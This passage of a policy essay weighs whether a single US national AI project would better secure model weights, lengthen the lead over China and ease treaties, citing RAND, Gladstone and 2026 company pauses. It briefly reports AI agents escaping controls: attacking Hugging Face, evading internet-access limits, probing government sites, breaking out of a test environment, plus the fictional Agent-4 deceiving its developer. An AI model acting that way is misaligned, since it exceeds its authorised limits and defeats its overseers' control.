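Many of the precautions around a commercial model run on the developer's servers, which screen requests, look for suspicious patterns of use and cut off abusive customers, and none of this comes with the stolen files. Training also makes the model tend to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that tendency away, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's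 Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The developer also cannot recall or repair a stolen copy.

The theft of a model matters more the further that model is ahead of what anyone can download. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short overview of the field, says that most of the known frontier Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights. A state would gain little by stealing an American model that is no better than these.

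### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into buildings, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
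|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Far fewer people with access, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
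| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker gives to stealing the weights. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they mount only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but that people could only "plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system.

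In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Nobody knew how to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and some of the necessary equipment, such as hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, did not exist. Governments already know how to meet other requirements, such as giving the weights the same protection as top-secret intelligence, but companies mostly don't.

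The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would already be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. Either view undermines the argument that security requires a national project, because companies could protect the weights themselves if the first were right, and even the government couldn't protect them if the second were. The argument holds only if SL5 is achievable, but only with the state's help. Most later work assumes this, though it remains a judgment by specialists that nobody has tested on a frontier model.

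### Where the developers stand

Developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier labs are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have begun SL4. This is one person's guess, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic saw no plausible way to protect against state-backed thieves in time.

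*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from the national security agencies. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

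The most concrete work on SL5, the top level, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements.

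One proposed security design is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It uses a network with no outside connection. Inside the network are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved code can run. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would make it too slow to carry the weights out, even if every other defense failed. However, this design might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

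The Task Force's target is earlier than Gekker and colleagues' estimate, since five years from July 2026 is mid-2031. A government takeover would not remove most of the delay, because chip designers have to include security features years before the chips are available, and secure buildings take time to build. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, a national project founded in 2027 could spend most of the dangerous period below SL5.

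### What only a state can supply

Companies can buy most of what SL1 to SL4 require. At the top level they lack legal powers and secret knowledge more than money. Four things stand out:

- Vetting. Government investigators can examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel in depth, and an applicant who lies to them may be committing a crime. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private imitation with five grades of trust, but call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can be good enough.
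- Counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to recruit lab employees, and how. They can also test a lab's defenses with methods that private testers don't have.
- Classified facilities. A company can build a room to the government's standard for secret intelligence, but only the government can approve it for classified material. The Department of Energy already runs guarded sites for nuclear weapons work.
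- Physical defense and deterrence. A company can hire guards. It can't defend the airspace over a data center or threaten another state with retaliation. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority of all.

Labs depend on the government for some of these more than others. A lab that handled no classified material could do without government approval of its rooms, but it has no substitute for knowing what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

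### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most alarming account of security at the labs. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on the national security risks of AI. They spent a year asking more than 100 people how a government-backed superintelligence project could work. The interviewees included lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data center executives.

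"All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," they write (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They rely mainly on the judgment of unnamed people, such as a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. One lab researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that together would have let an employee access and take the company's most valuable weights. He said managers had known about the weaknesses for months without acting, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

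Readers can't check most of this. The report has long redactions, many of its sources have a professional interest in espionage, and the researcher who described the two weaknesses was reporting an opportunity for theft, not an actual theft. Harris and Harris go beyond their evidence when they advise readers to assume that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab. They cite some public cases, including a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who obtained a key to Microsoft customers' data. These show that China tries hard and sometimes succeeds against large companies. Some labs quite likely have a spy on the staff, but to accept "all" and "almost certainly", readers have to trust people they can't identify.

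In November 2024 the two toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the center's security lead estimated that this would put the $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. One operator said inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Many components in American data centers come from China. One company in Taiwan makes about 70% of the world's supply of a small controller chip that supervises servers and has privileged access to them.

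A national project would inherit all of these weaknesses. Harris and Harris warn that a project built from today's components could contain Chinese sabotage devices from the start, and that moving the supply chains to America would take years. They also criticize the government's vetting. Several of their interviewees said the process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful information, so the project would need a better one. The report is therefore good evidence that the labs need the government's help, but much weaker evidence that the government is ready to give it.

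Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalize the labs, put them under contract or offer them incentives. They say America must fix the weaknesses they found with or without a national project.

### One target or several

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in, including its software, suppliers, buildings and people. Supporters of a merger argue that one project has a smaller attack surface than several labs, each with its own network and staff. A thief who would be satisfied with any frontier model needs to steal from only one lab, and can target the one with the weakest defenses.

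Suppose three labs have equally good models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A merged project could then be more than twice as likely to lose its weights as each lab was without increasing the overall risk. But the risks aren't independent, because the labs use the same kinds of chips and much of the same open-source software, and the same few intelligence services target all of them. If every attack that worked on one lab worked on all three, the chance would be 20% with or without a merger. The chance for three separate labs is somewhere between 20% and 49%, so a merger should reduce the risk if nothing else changes.

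However, a foreign intelligence service could concentrate its best people on a single project, which would be a more valuable target because it held the whole country's pooled talent and chips. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expected thieves to try harder. On RAND's scale, founding a national superintelligence project might move the theft of American weights from one of a hundred standard operations to one of a handful of top priorities. The project would then need SL5 security, even if SL4 had been adequate for a company.

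The weights could also be more vulnerable during the transition. China would probably react when the merger was announced, years before the secure buildings were ready. In the meantime, the project would be moving staff, files and computers between organizations, which makes unusual activity harder to notice.

A merger might not shrink the attack surface. If three labs that each had 500 people working near the weights merged and cut the duplicated jobs, a foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to try to recruit. But if the government then tripled the staff to beat China, the service would have many more.

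The security of the weights probably depends more on whether customers can use the model than on how many developers there are. A model on sale has to be online, and RAND thought that this alone made it impossible to protect from the most capable states. A national project could keep its best model on an isolated network because it would not need the sales. A private lab could do the same with a model it used only for its own research, and a law could require it to, but the lab would lose revenue. The national project's security advantage here therefore comes from not needing revenue, and it would disappear if the project supplied its model to the armed forces and dozens of agencies, since each connection would be another way in.

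### How well states have kept secrets

The Manhattan Project had fenced towns, censored mail and its own counterintelligence officers, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. One source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who was already spying for Moscow when he arrived with the British team in 1943. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory at 18, sought out Soviet contacts in New York in October 1944 and volunteered what he knew.

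The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and the public did not learn of his spying until the 1990s.

The atomic spies Fuchs and Hall passed on ideas, which are far harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so slow connections and restricted physical access can do a lot to prevent their theft. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some algorithmic insights to another expert in ten minutes, and that a single such insight could make training ten times more efficient. The atomic spies are therefore a good guide to the security of research secrets but a poor one to that of weights. A state project might protect its weights and still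 lose much of its lead through conversations between researchers and outsiders.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suffered a loss that more closely resembled a theft of model weights. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on such tools, had copied the year before. The agency's investigators could not tell whether he had taken 180 gigabytes or 34 terabytes. They found that staff had shared administrator passwords, and admitted that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it.

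By then the NSA had lost hacking tools of its own. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016, and the public still doesn't know who its members were. Other attackers built one of the tools into WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread worldwide in 2017. RAND cites estimates that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. A government had made a dangerous capability and failed to keep it, and strangers used it without restraint, which is close to what people fear from stolen weights.

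Vetting did not prevent the best-known leaks by insiders either. Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of documents and gave some to journalists in 2013. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for sharing secret documents with an online chat group. Some of his superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he had no need to see but failed to report it properly.

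Vetting can create a security risk because it produces a file on everyone the state trusts. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. The records included answers to a long questionnaire about applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which would help anyone trying to recruit or blackmail them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs collect a private version of the same questionnaire.

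These cases are a biased sample, because secrets a state successfully protects don't make the news. Companies have a bad record too. RAND lists Google and Microsoft alongside US intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. No good figures exist for comparing how well governments and companies protect their secrets.

The cases suggest that the number of people with access matters more than who employs them. More than a million Americans have Top Secret clearances, and Teixeira could read intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. An enclave that only a few dozen people could enter would expose model weights to far fewer people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable.

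### Giving several companies the same protection

The United States already protects military secrets inside private companies. Roughly 10,000 contractors hold facility clearances, which let them do classified work with government-vetted employees under government inspection. Gekker and colleagues recommend adapting this system to AI labs, with tailored background checks for people who handle sensitive weights but no classified information. They also propose that the government share classified warnings with labs, test their defenses, and let them use secure computing sites at the Department of Energy.

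Protecting several labs could cost much more than protecting one, since isolated data centers are expensive and few people have experience defending against intelligence services. If there are only enough of these people to secure one site well, a merger would have a real advantage. The government could reduce the cost by building one site for several labs to share, each with its own locked section, but this would bring back some of the danger of a single target.

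Besides the cost, companies have weak incentives to secure their model weights. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company pays for its security while most of the benefit goes to the public, so it will buy too little. It also fears falling behind while it improves security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that executives probably expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, though he stressed that he was guessing. Subsidies could help with the cost, and a security rule that applied to every lab could reduce the fear of falling behind. The director of a national project would still have to decide how many months of progress to give up for security while China was catching up.

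Stopping the most capable spies therefore probably requires the state's help, but the state doesn't have to run the only lab to provide it. The security case for a merger is strongest if time is short and the government can secure only one site before dangerous models arrive.

### What secrecy would cost safety research

Strict security would hinder some of the research that makes models safer. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, needs direct access to the weights, and researchers usually work by trying one small change after another. Under the Task Force's draft, they would have to work inside a weight enclave, which bans interactive programming and runs only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. An experiment that now takes an afternoon could wait days for approval. Tests that only involve questioning a model would be affected less, because they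 don't need the weights.

The security measures would also burden the people working on the project. Thiergart and colleagues want to confine the isolated network to guarded areas without windows or wireless devices, where anyone below the highest level of trust needs an escort. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions slow research and make it harder to attract talented people. Outside experts would need clearance before they could look for mistakes, and safety researchers might not be allowed to publish methods that other developers could use.

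Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against spies largely overlap with defenses against an AI system that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, and an isolated network with a slow outbound connection would make such an escape harder.

A private lab at SL5 would face these burdens too, but a merger would make them harder to avoid because every frontier researcher in the country would work under the same rules. With several developers, the government could reserve the strictest level for the most dangerous models and leave researchers freer to study the rest. A single project could also vary security by model, but security officers who are held responsible for leaks and not for slow research have little reason to allow it.

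Vetting staff could be the largest drawback. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris say China pressures such people through relatives at home, so the danger is real, but excluding them would remove some of the best staff. They suggest expanding a program that gives foreign experts limited access at the national laboratories.

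The United States has previously made the mistake of driving out a foreign scientist over security fears. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because it suspected him of communist ties. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

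## Using a lead to slow down

Good security can protect a country's lead in AI, but the lead only makes AI safer if its holders use the time well. Many supporters of a merger want the leader to get well ahead, use the lead for safety work once its models become dangerous, and still finish first.

If the leader finishes a model in September and a rival matches it the following March, the lead was six months. The usable lead is the part of that time the leader can give up and still be confident of finishing first. It is shorter than the full lead because the leader has to allow for theft, mistakes in its own estimate, and a rival that speeds up.

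The argument has four premises:

1. A lead exists, and it is long enough to matter.
2. The people who hold it know roughly how long it is.
3. They are willing to use it.
4. The extra time makes the resulting systems safer.

Merging the developers would directly change only the length of the lead. Its effect on the other factors would depend on who ran the project and what they knew about their rivals.

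### How a merger changes the lead

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the leading developer needs 18 months to build some dangerous system and its foreign rival needs 24.

| What happens | Leader needs | Rival needs | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| A merger makes the leader 20% faster | 15 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| The rival also becomes 20% faster | 15 months | 20 months | 5 months |
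| The merger also costs three months of disruption | 18 months | 20 months | 2 months |

When both sides speed up by the same percentage, the lead shrinks, because the percentage takes more months off the longer schedule. The rival would need to become only about 14% faster to cancel the leader's entire gain. A national project that frightened China into a crash program could therefore leave the United States with a shorter lead than before. Both countries would also reach the dangerous system sooner, giving legislators and everyone else outside the project less time to prepare.

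Theft makes planning harder still. If a leader is six months ahead and there is a 50% chance that a rival steals everything, its expected lead is three months, but its actual lead is either six months or zero. If it slows down by three months, it will finish three months behind if the theft has happened and leave half of its lead unused if it hasn't. The leader might not know whether the theft has happened. The CIA admitted that it might never have noticed the loss of its hacking tools if the thief had kept quiet.

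A merger could also lengthen the usable lead without making anyone faster. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company two months ahead of the next American developer and eight months ahead of China can use at most two months of its lead to slow down by itself if it wants to stay first. If all the American developers merged, they could use up to eight months.

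This is a real advantage over unregulated competition, though an enforceable rule that slowed every American developer together would free the same eight months.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. Since 2023 every model at the top of this index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

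Other estimates are close to this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, but an independent index by Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, and at least four.

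All these estimates depend on release dates, and American companies often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A lead of six to nine months therefore seems reasonable.

Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reported about 3% in October. These percentages measure differences in test scores rather than time. If the best models all get most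 of the questions right, a gap of a few points can take many months to close.

Edwards and Emberson found in a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. This lag is how long it takes before anyone in the world can download a capability that a closed model already has. It doesn't directly measure how far behind China is, because an American company could shorten the lag by publishing a better open-weight model, and a Chinese company could keep its best model closed.

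The lag between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the lag between China and America, because the strongest open models now mostly come from China. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and NDTV reported this as China catching up with America. The open lag is useful for estimating how long the world has to prepare for widespread misuse, but estimating how long an American project could slow down requires the lag of the best Chinese models, published or not.

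The lead also varies widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. In joint British and American tests of hacking ability, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. A national project may therefore have its shortest lead in coding, where it would need one most.

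### What slowing down would cost

The examples so far assumed that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. They train on the answers of American models (distillation), buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind saves energy because the one in front blocks the wind.

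The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months. If that is right, a slowdown in America would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from.

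The same estimate gives a rough idea of what a limit on computing power would do. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling equals a little over three months of progress. If American labs gave up half their computing power, they would fall back by about three months, and their lead would shrink by three months or somewhat less. That fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. But three months is nearly half of a seven-month lead, and the cut would provide only about three months of extra time.

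The benefit from drafting also has a limit, because once Chinese developers had learned what they could from the last American release, a longer American pause would no longer slow them down much. The estimates depend on limited evidence about distillation, and American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

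A national project could stop selling its best models, which would end this kind of copying and might move the lead closer to 13 months. This is one of the better arguments for a state project, but a law could make private companies do the same, as with security. Holding back a release doesn't slow the research inside the lab, so the project would still have to decide to use the extra months for safety.

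### Misjudging a rival

Governments have often been badly wrong about their lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. In the late 1950s many American officials made the opposite mistake and believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful.

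The rival's program was secret in both cases. Estimates of the AI lead are much better because Chinese companies publish their models quickly and anyone can test them. If an American national project led China to start a secret one, that evidence would disappear, and each government would have to rely on spies. The American lead might then be longer but harder to measure, and officials who aren't sure how far ahead they are will probably assume the worst.

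### Two sets of plans

The best-known story about using a lead to slow down is *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with two endings that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In both endings, a leading American company called OpenBrain finds signs in autumn 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is deceiving it. China is about two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

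In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts the model down. It goes back to an older system and builds new ones that reason in text people can read. Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry, to shut down the trailing American projects and move most of their chips to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which helps make up for the lost time. In the other ending, the committee votes to carry on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

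The merger helps in this story, but it comes after the decision to slow down and doesn't cause it. The happy ending also requires the researchers to solve the main technical problems within months. Even then, a small committee ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not present this ending as a recommendation.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, drew up plans that depend on how much political will there is. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the available time shrinks along with the will:

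- Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement, which could allow a slowdown of about ten years.
- Plan B assumes that the US government makes lengthening the American lead a top national security priority, which could leave one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C assumes that the leading company is willing to spend much of a lead of a few months, without much help from the government.
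- Plan D assumes that the leading company isn't willing to do this, so a few dozen concerned employees at most have to do what they can.

A national project would fit most naturally into Plan B, but the government could also carry it out by protecting several companies and restricting China's access to chips. A harder problem is that one to three years is longer than most estimates of the present lead. In February 2025, Amodei proposed a similar plan to keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of it for safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. By his own later estimate, the United States' lead is at most half that long.

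### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program was still at an early stage. The United States was far ahead of Germany, but the project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder than after the German surrender.

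Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Historians usually name him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In an essay four decades later, he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his doubts could not spread.

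The comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States was still at war, so American leaders could expect delay to mean more deaths, and nobody was asking for more time to make the bomb safe. This case is therefore weak evidence that a state would refuse to slow down for safety, but better evidence that a large project can continue for a new purpose when the original reason for hurrying disappears, and that very few people inside it will object.

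States do sometimes stop developing a weapon. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. But his advisers saw little military value in those weapons, and hardly anyone in Washington thinks that about advanced AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) reports that Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States can't risk losing its lead.

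### The company pauses of 2026

Private developers have recently slowed down several times, which many people expected competition to prevent.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
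| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused training in response to incidents involving its own agents. The August pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got past the controls on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press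 instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarized. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns.

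Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is closer to what supporters of using a lead to slow down have in mind, because the company says no incident caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow down enough to be safe. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if safety and security haven't improved enough by then. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

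Outsiders have no good way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage. However, Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Anthropic has also begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who could check such claims if they get enough access.

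The delay probably matters less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research carries on. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay it by about two months.

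These pauses show that private companies can stop valuable work without a government order. They are much weaker evidence that companies could pause for several months. Six weeks is shorter than the gap that often separates American companies, and only about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models, and it released new ones ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A six-month pause would probably let another American company overtake it, and investors would be unlikely to react as well to that.

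There is one longer example. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But Anthropic delayed only the release of a finished model, and it could keep developing the next one in the meantime.

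No U.S. government project has faced the same choice with AI. The companies have at least shown that they will sometimes stop for weeks, so anyone who expects a national project to stop for longer needs to explain why its leaders would be more willing than the companies to do so.

### How much safety the time would buy

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to study today's models and improve alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is far shorter, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an agreement with China. If he is right, neither a merger nor a domestic law could provide enough time. The present lead is too short even for the extra year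 or two Amodei described, though a longer lead might be enough if his estimate is right.

Nobody can settle this yet, because researchers don't know how hard it is to align a system much more capable than people. In *AI 2027* the crucial work takes months, which is possible but would be lucky. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. A national project would have the same difficulty, and could reach the end of its lead without its leaders knowing whether the system was safe enough to use.

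How developers use the extra time matters as much as its length. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, but if they stayed for a year they would do 100, with no further delay to training. A developer that never pauses but keeps a large safety staff could therefore do more safety research than one that pauses briefly and then returns its staff to their previous work.

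A delay is most clearly useful when something has to be ready before the next model exists. Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to strengthen the computing clusters that will hold the new weights. If it trained the model first and secured the clusters afterwards, a thief could take the weights in between. An early delay is less clearly useful for alignment research, because some of the problems may only appear in more capable models. A leader that used up its lead early would have studied weaker systems and have no time left to study the dangerous ones.

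Waiting has its own risk, because AI may be speeding up its own development. The research organization METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was much of the reason. If American and Chinese developers both moved twice as fast, the same difference in ability would amount to half as much time, so a seven-month lead would shrink to three and a half months just as there were more dangerous models to examine.

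## One national project as a party to international agreements

An agreement with China could give safety researchers far more time than any American lead could. Greenblatt's Plan A, which assumes a strong international agreement, allows about ten years. Supporters of a merger argue that it would make an agreement easier to reach. A president who ran the country's only frontier project could promise Beijing a limit on training, order the project to obey it, and open one program to inspectors instead of five.

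A rival can safely sign an agreement with a government only if that government has the authority to make its developers do what it has promised. The government also needs credibility, meaning the rival has good reason to expect it to keep the promise for years, including under later presidents. The rival must also be able to verify that the government is keeping the promise.

### What law can do without ownership

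Governments routinely use laws to control companies they don't own. Congress could cap the size of training runs, and OpenAI would have to obey, just as Nvidia must obey limits on the chips it can sell to China. Ownership makes enforcement quicker, but a treaty limit would apply to the whole country, including any cloud company or start-up with enough chips. A government with a national project would therefore still need a law against other large training runs, and officials to enforce it. A government that could enforce such a law could also hold five companies to the treaty limit.

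State ownership of frontier AI probably wouldn't make a country's commitment to an agreement much more credible. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although the state controlled every American weapon that either treaty covered. A president can secretly change an order to a national project, but changing a statute takes a public vote in Congress. A weakness of relying on law is that companies that lost money under a limit would lobby to end it, but they would also have a motive to report a competitor that broke it.

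Verification depends on access to chips, records and staff. A law can require private sites to admit inspectors. A government can admit them to a site it owns without asking anyone, but it can also keep them out.

### The plans of 1946

Ownership was a major concern in the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was among the consultants who wrote it.

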